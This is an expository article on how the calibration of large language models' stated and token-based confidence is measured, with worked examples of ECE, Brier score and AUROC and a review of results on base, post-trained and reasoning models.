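# Overconfidence in Large Language Models: How Stated Confidence Is Measured and Corrected, and What It Means for Claims about Debate

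## What it means for a confidence to be calibrated

A large language model is overconfident if it tends to report a higher chance of being right than the share of its answers that are right. Large language models are programs that continue text, and they are the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When a user asks how likely an answer is to be correct, the model can write a number, such as 90%. Researchers call this number the model's stated confidence, or verbalised confidence. People and software act on it. For example, a company might send only the low-confidence answers to a human reviewer. That works only if the numbers have some known relation to how often the answers are right. Many of the tools for checking that relation come from weather forecasting (Resin, 2026, *Calibration in Context*), and others come from psychologists who study human judgement.

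### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or single characters. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 of them. At each step the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

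$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$. In Barolo's illustration, a model that has just read "The study found that" might give 8% to "participants" and 6% to "women", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Researchers can also read a confidence directly off these probabilities. This token-probability confidence need not agree with the number the model writes.

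Developers first train a model only to predict the next token. This gives a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, they tune it on examples of instructions with good responses and usually apply reinforcement learning, a method that makes highly rated outputs more likely. A post-trained model works with a chat template, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a fixed format that assigns each message a role, such as user or assistant. Many post-trained models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Models that developers train to do this at length are called reasoning models. In the debates in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), two models argue opposite sides of a motion over several rounds and report after each speech how likely they are to win.

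### Calibration and the average gap

Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, one expects 80 to be correct. If $C$ is the confidence and $Z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, perfect calibration means

$$P(Z = 1 \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c.$$

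No finite test can establish calibration for every value of $c$, so researchers rely on summary measures, which differ in what they detect. Suppose, for example, that a model answers 100 questions. It states 95% confidence in 60 of its answers, of which 48 are right, and 60% confidence in the other 40, of which 28 are right.

The simplest measure is overconfidence, the mean confidence minus the accuracy:

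$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i$$

Here the mean confidence is (60 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.60) / 100, or 81%, and the accuracy is 76%, so the model is overconfident by the difference, 5 percentage points. A negative difference would mean underconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition of overconfidence from psychology.

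Five points sounds modest, but it is the net result of two larger errors in opposite directions. The answers at 95% are right 80% of the time, so they are 15 points too confident. The answers at 60% are right 70% of the time, so they are 10 points too cautious. The expected calibration error (ECE) keeps such errors from cancelling. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

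$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

In the example this gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. Because the formula discards the sign, a high ECE can't show whether a model is too sure or too cautious, so Michael and colleagues also report overconfidence. Reporting overconfidence without ECE is just as risky, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the model lowered each stated confidence by five points, to 90% and 55%, its overconfidence would be exactly zero, but its ECE would still be 0.12.

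### The Brier score and why it is proper

The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - z_i)^2$$

A right answer at 95% adds 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.9025. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The mean over the 100 answers is 0.1975. If the model had stated 76% for every answer, it would have had a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.1824, so varying its confidence made the forecast worse.

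The reason becomes visible when one splits the score into parts. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the derivation for the case where only a few confidence values occur. Give each confidence value its own bin $b$, as in the formula for the ECE, and write $a$ for the overall accuracy. The score is then a reliability term (REL) minus a resolution term (RES) plus an uncertainty term:

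$$\text{Brier} = \text{REL} - \text{RES} + a(1-a)$$

where

$$\text{REL} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl(\text{conf}(b) - \text{acc}(b)\bigr)^2, \qquad \text{RES} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(b) - a\bigr)^2.$$

The first term, despite its name, is the penalty for miscalibration. The second is a credit for sorting the answers into groups that differ in accuracy, and the third depends only on the overall accuracy. In the example, the score is 0.0175 − 0.0024 + 0.1824 = 0.1975. The model's two confidence levels carry a little information, since one group is right 80% of the time and the other 70%, but the credit for this is about a seventh of the penalty. If the model kept the same two groups and stated confidences of 80% and 70%, the penalty would be zero and the score would fall to 0.1800, slightly better than the flat forecast.

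A scoring rule is proper, in the definition of Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she actually holds, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The Brier score passes this test. If an answer has a true probability $p$ of being right and the forecaster reports $q$, the expected score is

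$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the first is zero only at $q = p$. The squaring is essential because scoring the plain distance between confidence and outcome would reward exaggeration. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, a report of 80% would then receive an average penalty of 0.32, and a report of 100% only 0.20. According to *Classifier Calibration* (2021), Brier remarked when he proposed the score that forecasters could not "game" it.

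ECE does not always favor the more informative forecast. Reporting 80% for one group of answers and 70% for the other gives an ECE of zero, but so does reporting 76% for every answer, which gives no information about any particular one. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same objection, using the example of a classifier that ignores its input and still has a perfect ECE. In a finite sample, the better forecaster can even score worse. If the true rate in the first group is 80% but 50 of its 60 answers happen to be right, the correct forecast has a nonzero ECE, while a constant forecast equal to the observed overall accuracy has an ECE of zero.

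This has led to at least one bad recommendation. Resin re-examined a method for recalibrating image classifiers that earlier work had ranked best by a variant of ECE. On a benchmark with 100 image classes, the method cut the miscalibration part of the Brier score by more than 90%, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3% and the overall Brier score more than doubled.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

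Discrimination is the ability of a confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, define it as the probability that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one. Ties count half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(C_{\text{right}} > C_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(C_{\text{right}} = C_{\text{wrong}})$$

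A value of 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. The example has 76 right and 24 wrong answers, which form 1,824 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 576 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 336, and the remaining 912, half of all pairs, are ties. Counting each tie as half gives (576 + 456) / 1,824, or about 0.57, which is only slightly better than chance.

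*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Any rescaling that preserves this order therefore leaves AUROC unchanged. A model that gave 52% confidence to every right answer and 51% to every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC, but its numbers would be useless as probabilities. The table compares four ways the model could have assigned confidences to the same 100 answers.

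| Confidence on the 60 and the 40 answers | Overconfidence (points) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 60% (the original) | 5 | 0.13 | 0.1975 | 0.57 |
| 90% and 55% | 0 | 0.12 | 0.1950 | 0.57 |
| 80% and 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.1800 | 0.57 |
| 76% and 76% | 0 | 0 | 0.1824 | 0.50 |

Real models can come close to the last row, perfect calibration with no discrimination. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared recalibrated stated confidence with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on 842 questions. Their ECEs were almost the same, 0.033 and 0.034, but the probe had about 1.6 times the resolution because the stated numbers clustered around the overall accuracy. Which property matters more depends on the use. Someone deciding whether to rely on a single answer needs a calibrated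 number, while a system that sends its least certain tenth of answers to a reviewer needs only a good ranking. Kim and Kang advise researchers to report a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside ECE.

### Bins and round numbers

The example used only two confidence values, so each could have its own bin. With more values, researchers have to group them into intervals, most often ten of equal width, and the choice affects the result. If the example used just two bins, divided at 50%, both groups would fall in the upper one. Their errors would partly cancel, and the ECE would drop from 0.13 to 0.05, the same as the overconfidence. Splitting a bin never lowers the ECE and often raises it, but some of that rise can be noise, because a bin with few answers gives a poor estimate of accuracy.

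Language models make this problem worse by writing round numbers. On questions about life expectancy, Michael and colleagues found that 91.4% of the confidences from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% of those from reasoning models. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, 2026) found that one model used only eight different values on a whole dataset and reported exactly 95% more than half the time. Most bins are then empty or nearly empty, and one or two bins determine the ECE.

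Round numbers also tend to fall on the edges of bins. Guo and colleagues include the upper edge in each bin, so an answer at 90% goes in the same bin as answers at 85%. Michael and colleagues include the lower edge in their calibration plots, so an answer at 90% goes with those at 95%, and they keep a separate bin for exactly 100%.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, measured how much the choice of bins can change the expected calibration error (ECE). For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the ECE was 0.082 with ten bins, 0.095 with fifteen and 0.102 with twenty. It fell to 0.051 with ten bins that each held about the same number of answers. The model's answers and confidences were the same in every case. Bins with equal numbers of answers don't fully solve the problem either, because 41% of the answers had a stated confidence of 95%, which is too many for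 a bin meant to hold a tenth of all answers.

ECE depends on the choice of bins, but it isn't arbitrary. In Dai and Wang's tests, the confidence scales ranked in the same order at every number of bins. Kim and Kang found that changing the ECE estimator moved their comparison of stated and token-probability confidence by at most 0.027 on average, much less than changing the prompt did. When papers use different bins, an ECE difference of 0.02 or 0.03 probably means little, but a difference of 0.15 is unlikely to come from the bins alone.

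### Being right and beating a rival

So far confidence has meant the chance that an answer is right, but in debate studies it means the chance of winning. The psychology of overconfidence gives good reason to keep the two apart. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish overestimation, an inflated view of one's own performance, from overplacement, an inflated view of how it compares with others'. A student who thinks she got five quiz questions right when she got three has overestimated herself, and if she also thinks she came top of the class when half the class did better, she has overplaced herself too. Moore and Healy's third form is overprecision, which is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. When the question is how sure someone is of a given answer, overprecision and overestimation are the same thing.

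In people, overestimation and overplacement often move in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own performance but believe they did worse than others, and on easy tasks they do the reverse. Moore and Healy argue that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they guess closer to their prior expectations, especially when judging others. Suppose everyone expects to score five on a quiz, but it is so hard that everyone scores two. A participant might guess that she scored three and the others scored four, which overestimates her own score but still places her below them. In one experiment Moore and Healy cite, participants facing a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon gave themselves, on average, a 6% chance of beating a fellow student.

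We therefore cannot use a model's overconfidence on difficult questions to infer how it will rate its chances against an opponent. Calibration is also measured differently in the two cases. Confidence in an answer is checked against an answer key. For debates, Prasad and Nguyen use the fact that one side's win is the other side's loss, so the two sides' chances should add up to 100% and average 50%. If both debaters report 70%, they are overconfident by 20 points on average, and we can know this without a judge or knowing which side was right. This holds only for the average over both sides. A single debater at 70% may be perfectly calibrated if it is the stronger of the two, and a debater that reported 50% every time would meet the standard even if it could not tell the debates it wins from those it loses.

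## Confidence read from token probabilities

In a debate study, a debater's confidence is the number the model writes. When a question has an answer key, researchers can instead compute confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer's tokens, or from how often the model gives the same answer when asked the question repeatedly.

### The probability of an answer letter

Multiple choice is the simplest case. The prompt lists the options with letters and ends with "Answer:", so the next token should be a letter. The researcher reads the probabilities of the letters and rescales them to add up to one. If A has 0.60, B 0.15, C 0.03 and D 0.02, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.20, the model's confidence in A is 0.60 / 0.80, or 75%. A single pass through the model gives the confidence in every option.

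This method requires token probabilities, which are available to anyone running an open model but often not to users of commercial models. Michael and colleagues could get probabilities for only the five most likely tokens from GPT-4o, so they assigned zero probability to any answer option not among them. They got no probabilities from OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, the probabilities that the largest models gave to the answer letters were well calibrated, as long as the prompt showed the lettered options. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. It got much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the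 above", which even the largest model chose too rarely. Letter probabilities are therefore a better guide to how the listed options compare than to whether any of them is right.

### The probability of a longer answer

For an answer of several tokens, the model's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the question $x$ and the tokens before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

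The product shrinks with length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer gets 0.81 and a twenty-token answer 0.12. The usual remedy is the length-normalised probability, the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x)^{1/n}$$

Both answers then score 0.9. Kim and Kang use this as their token score. Computing it takes no extra pass through the model if the software keeps the probabilities while the model writes, and one pass if the text already exists.

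A length-normalised probability is not the probability of any event, and it can be high even when the model gives a low probability to the one token that matters. For example, if a model gives 0.99 to each of nineteen routine tokens in a twenty-token sentence and 0.10 to the name that answers the question, the sentence's length-normalised probability is 0.88.

### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues used the probability of a single token to measure a model's confidence in an answer of any length. They sampled an answer from the model, put it into a second prompt as a "proposed answer", and asked the model whether it was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the "True" option. The method requires one extra short prompt per answer.

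Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With twenty examples it became reasonably calibrated, though its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones improved less. Showing the model five of its own samples before it judged one of them also helped, clearly on short answers and less on code and worked mathematics. The task is difficult partly because a model tends to rate its own samples as plausible. Models of every size classified answers from smaller models more easily.

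### Agreement among repeated samples

The fourth reading needs only the model's text. The researcher asks the same question many times with random sampling, groups the answers by meaning, and uses the largest group's share as the confidence. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) took ten samples per question because token probabilities were unavailable for many of the commercial models they studied. They used another language model to decide which answers were equivalent. They also estimated P(True) by sampling, counting how often the model called its answer true.

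Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) used fifty samples in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. The number of samples limits the precision of the estimate. If a model gives an answer 70% of the time, the standard error is about 14 percentage points with ten samples and 6 with fifty. Tian and colleagues nevertheless saw no meaningful gain in calibration when they doubled their samples for GPT-3.5. Sampling settings also affect the estimate. For Claude, Tian and colleagues kept the default, which drew only from the most likely tokens that together held 70% of the probability. This removes rare answers and should make agreement among samples look higher than it is.

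Semantic entropy, which Nakkiran and colleagues credit to Farquhar and colleagues (2024), uses all the groups and not just the largest. If group $k$ holds a share $p_k$ of the samples, it is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

Suppose 35 of 50 answers mean Paris, 10 Rome and 5 Lyon. The agreement is 70% and the entropy, in natural logarithms, is 0.80. If the other 15 answers each named a different city, the agreement would still be 70% but the entropy would be 1.42. Entropy can rank answers by how uncertain the model is, but it must be converted into a probability before its calibration error can be measured.

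| Reading | Access needed | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer letter | Probabilities of the letter tokens | One pass, one token |
| Length-normalised probability | Probability of every token in the answer | Nothing extra, or one pass over existing text |
| P(True) | Probability of one token after a second prompt | One short prompt, more if the model also sees other samples |
| Agreement or semantic entropy | Text only | Ten to fifty full answers, plus the work of grouping them |

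### Why next-token training calibrates tokens

During pre-training, the model's loss at each step is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If a token follows a certain kind of context with frequency $p$ and the model predicts it with probability $q$, the expected loss (treating all other tokens as one alternative) is

$$-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q).$$

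The derivative with respect to $q$ is zero only at $q = p$, where the loss is lowest. Log loss is therefore a strictly proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions and right on 60% of them. If each answer is treated only as right or wrong, the model's expected loss is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673.

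A proper score has its minimum at the true probabilities, but training may not reach that minimum. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment to its probabilities, such as lowering every 70% to 60%, would reduce its loss. They then assume that pre-training finds the adjustments that are easy to learn. This assumption would also explain why image classifiers, which train on a similar loss, are sometimes badly overconfident. Developers of image classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training after the loss on new data starts to rise, while developers of language models monitor that loss and stop when it rises.

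The argument applies to predicting the next token in text like the training text. If half of the documents that mention a myth repeat it as fact, a probability of 0.5 for the mythical ending is perfectly calibrated, even though the myth is false. Nakkiran and colleagues would therefore not be surprised by miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues did find good calibration on this test, but in the lettered format, which lists the true answer among the options.

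Token probabilities are even harder to read as confidence when answers are long, because the training loss scores one token at a time, while truth depends on the whole answer. A correct sentence can have a tiny probability because there are many other ways to phrase it. To correct its confidence that the answer is "Paris", a model would have to change the probability of every sentence that gives that answer, starting with the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model can learn to do this only if it can predict, before writing anything, how likely it is to give each possible answer, however phrased. If so, base models should be calibrated on the meaning of their answers when they answer directly, but may not be when they have to reason first.

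The theory's main predictions held in experiments, though Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that parts of it remain conjecture. In more than 650 evaluations, covering four model families and four sets of questions, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with under a billion parameters. The researchers also compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version tuned on example responses, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than a version trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, using a loss that is not a proper score.

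### Base and post-trained models

Good calibration came with larger models. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) reported that T5 and similar models answered questions well but gave probabilities that matched their accuracy poorly. Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues found that their large base models were well calibrated. A version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked badly miscalibrated until they flattened all its probabilities by one fixed amount. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) showed the same contrast on part of MMLU. The pre-trained model's probabilities for the answer letters were close to its accuracy, but post-training made the match much worse.

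The GPT-4 comparison does not show how much of the loss of calibration comes from post-training itself and how much from the chat template. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the two in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They tested six open models, each available in both a base and a post-trained version, on four-option MMLU questions. The post-trained version answered once with the same plain prompt as the base model and once in its chat template. Confidence was the probability of the answer letter, and the table gives the ECE with ten equal-width bins.

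| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Post-training raised the average ECE by 0.131 and the template added another 0.027, so about five-sixths of the increase came from post-training. The proportions differ widely between model families, with the template accounting for about half of the increase in the two Llama models and almost none of it in Qwen3 4B. The increase from post-training also ranges from 0.022 in Llama 3.1 70B to 0.322 in Gemma 3 4B, which suggests that the training recipe has a large effect.

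Post-training raised average accuracy by 3.7 points, and the template raised it by 1.1. Calibration still got worse, with the average Brier score rising from 0.153 to 0.232.

The absolute values need some care because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe both scores as covering all four options of each question, while the published numbers fit the top answer alone. Gemma 3 4B in its chat template was right 58.1% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.416. At that accuracy, a score averaged over four options whose probabilities add up to at most one could not exceed 0.355. If the score covers only the top answer, complete certainty on every question would give 1 − 0.581, or 0.419. On this reading the model was almost certain of nearly everything, including the 42% of questions it got wrong. The comparison across the columns holds either way, since all three use the same measure.

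Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked the models directly for their confidence in each of the four options, presented one at a time as the answer. They used P(True), a stated percentage, and a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". With all three methods, every post-trained model had a higher ECE than its base version, with or without the template. From the base models to the post-trained models in their template, average ECE rose from 0.096 to 0.288 for P(True), from 0.393 to 0.608 for percentages, and from 0.340 to 0.501 for phrases. The template itself had a less consistent effect, and it lowered the ECE of P(True) in three of the six models.

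These values are much higher than those for letter probabilities, but the two sets are on different scales. When a model picks a letter, its probabilities for the four options add up to 100%. The total can exceed 100% when it rates each option separately, and the post-trained models' ratings added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the method. Three of every four rated options are also wrong by design, so a model that gave 100% to everything would have an ECE of 0.75 even if it could pick the right letter every time. An ECE of 0.608 for percentages against 0.220 for letters is therefore not evidence that stated confidence is worse than letter probabilities.

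### Where the readings break

Paraphrases split the probability of an answer. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives 0.4 to "Paris", 0.3 to "It's Paris" and 0.2 to "The capital of France is Paris". It puts 90% on Paris, but the most likely wording has only 40%. Length normalisation doesn't fix this because it still scores each wording separately. For this reason, Kadavath and colleagues considered it crucial to show the model the answer options, since "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would otherwise divide the probability between them. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* improved calibration by phrasing each answer in several ways. Grouping samples by meaning solves the problem more generally, but the result depends on the model that does the grouping.

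Token probabilities fail in a different way when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Michael and colleagues preregistered a comparison of stated confidence with token probabilities, but their prompts asked the models to reason first. Once the reasoning contains a phrase such as "therefore the answer should be: C", the letter C is by far the most likely continuation, whether or not the reasoning is sound. The probability then mostly measures whether the model will copy its own conclusion. Michael and colleagues still published the comparison, with a warning about this bias.

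Sampling whole chains of thought avoids the copying, but their agreement may not be calibrated either. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. If 30 of 50 chains reach the right number and the rest give various wrong ones, agreement is only 60% even though the most common answer is right. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on harder competition problems.

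A token-probability score depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang took fixed answers from five post-trained models on four datasets and computed the length-normalised probability of each answer after several different prompts. The average score was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The average ECE barely changed, from 0.309 to 0.308, because scores that had mostly been too low were now too high. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757 on average, with an increase in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, so the prompt changed the ranking of the answers as well as the level of their scores.

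Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction. Moving the word "Answer:" from the user's turn to the start of the model's turn made little difference. A cut-off chosen under one prompt, such as "send everything below 0.5 to a reviewer", would therefore select different answers under another. Changing the prompt in the same way had less effect when Kim and Kang gave the models lettered options, shifting the difference in AUROC between stated and token confidence by 0.043 on average, compared with 0.189 for free-text answers.

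## How overconfident models are when asked

Anyone can ask a model how sure it is, even when its token probabilities are hidden. The newest large set of results comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-written questions. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in autumn 2026, the most accurate model got 54.8% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 39 percentage points. The next two models had nearly the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51 percentage points.

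Like the ECE, this calibration error is based on the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, but it squares the gaps, averages the squares and takes the root. On the same bins it is never smaller than the ECE or the overconfidence, so the leading model's mean confidence was at most 94%. The measure doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but Scale Labs describes the errors as systematic overconfidence. When the test came out in 2025, accuracies were below 10% and errors above 80. On the current leaderboard, the 22 models with accuracy below 10% have an average error of 80, and the six with accuracy above 40% and a published error have an average of 42.

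The test is harsh because of how the organisers chose its questions. They sent a question to human review only if several leading models had failed it, and about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 90% confidence to 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. A filter that keeps only the questions it failed keeps those 100, and on them the model is overconfident by 90 points. This effect applies in full only to the models used as filters, so it should be smaller for later models.

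Errors in the answer key also raise measured overconfidence, because a confident correct answer then counts as a confident mistake. According to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

### Ways of asking

In most studies, the model gives its answer and a number for its confidence in the same reply. Tian and colleagues (2023) asked models for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct", on a scale from 0 to 1, and Kim and Kang adopted their prompt. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a scale from 0 to 10.

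For multiple-choice questions, Michael and colleagues had the model write a probability for every option and told it that the probabilities should add up to 1. They rescaled any that didn't, then used the favored option's probability as the model's confidence. This rules out the inflated totals that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues saw when models rated the options one at a time.

A model can also express its confidence by picking a phrase from a scale. The researcher must give each phrase a number before computing a calibration error. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reviews half a century of research in which people gave widely varying numbers to the same phrases, but for five phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", the numbers overlap enough between studies for the phrases to form a standard scale. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025)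 evaluated 80 models, and its measures of confidence included both a stated number and a measure based on the model's wording.

A short scale of phrases can carry less information than a number. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. Choosing the most common answer was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each answer by one of three confidence phrases raised this to 75.3%, and weighting it by a confidence score from 0 to 10 raised it to 78.3%. The experiment used one model, so the result is more an illustration than a general estimate.

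Researchers can also ask for a model's confidence after it has answered. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) calls this two-stage elicitation; in one-stage elicitation, a single reply contains both the answer and the confidence. Asking separately lets researchers substitute an answer the model never gave. Kim and Kang wrote an answer into the model's reply and let the model add only the probability. When the inserted answer was the model's own, its average confidence changed by at most 0.022 on any combination of model and dataset. With other answers, the stated confidence barely distinguished the correct one from a plausible wrong one, and it varied with how a correct answer was written.

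Details of the prompt can change a model's stated confidence without making it more informative. When Zhang and colleagues put criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the question, each raised the stated confidence and weakened its relation to the token probabilities. Telling the model to reflect its internal probabilities made no significant difference. Example answers with very high confidence scores raised the model's own scores, and examples that all had the same score made its scores cluster together. Asking for a confidence score did not itself disturb the answers, since accuracy stayed the same without the request.

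### Eleven models on six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues tested five reasoning models and six chat models from 2024 and 2025. Mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, so the models were overconfident by 9 points on average. They had preregistered the study, committing to an analysis before seeing the results.

Overconfidence varies widely between the question sets, which the average does not show. The table gives the mean over the eleven models, calculated from each model's published results.

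| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25.5 |
| HaluEval | Rating supplied answers, about half of them false | 52.1% | 68.9% | +16.8 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10.5 |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7.2 |
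| SciQ | Science trivia | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5.2 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12.4 |

If every question counts equally, these figures give a mean confidence of 81% and an accuracy of 72%. Both are lower than the headline values, but the gap is still 9 points. If every set counts equally, the gap is 7 points. The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets, except Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the eleven, which was slightly overconfident on both.

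No model is close to the LSAT-AR average, because the models fall into two groups. Four of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 95% to 97% of the puzzles, and the other seven solved 29% to 45%. The strong group had a mean confidence of 94%, about 2 points below its accuracy. The weak group had a mean confidence of 78% and an accuracy of 37%, so it was overconfident by 41 points. Both groups answered the same questions, but their accuracy differed by 59 points and their confidence by only 16.

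The results on this set are also the least reliable of the six, because Michael and colleagues kept only the 86 of 230 puzzles for which they had a usable reply from every model.

The HaluEval results should be read differently because the models did not choose the answers. The prompt presented each supplied answer as the model's own earlier reply and told the model not to change it. According to Kim and Kang, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer attributed to the user. Part of the 17-point gap may therefore come from the prompt's wording. Mean confidence under this prompt also varied widely between models. It was 96% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 54% for o3, while 52% of the answers were true.

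### LifeEval

Question sets such as SciQ and LSAT-AR differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary the difficulty while keeping subject and format the same. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

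The US Social Security Administration publishes life tables, so the researchers could compute the true probability for any guess. For a guess of $k$ years and a margin of $r$ years, given sex $s$ and minimum age $a$, it is

$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s)$$

where $S_i$ is the chance of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. If a model guesses 78 for a man who has reached 25, with a margin of five years, the formula adds up his chances of dying at each age from 73 to 83. A single death would show only whether the guess was right, but here every stated confidence has a known correct value. The difficulty of a question also has a definition: one minus the probability that the best possible guess would succeed.

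With a margin of one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of twenty years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. Stated confidence rose by 46 points from the hardest condition to the easiest, while the true probability rose by 82 points.

Reasoning models did much better than chat models.

| LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
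|---|---|---|
| Mean true probability of the guess | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of stated with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Confidences that are multiples of five | 61.1% | 91.4% |

The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time, so both groups guessed almost as well as anyone could and differed almost entirely in their confidence. Claude Haiku 3 was the extreme case, with overconfidence that rose by a full point for each point of difficulty, as happens when a model states about the same confidence whatever the margin. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, overconfidence rose by only 0.05 points for each point of difficulty.

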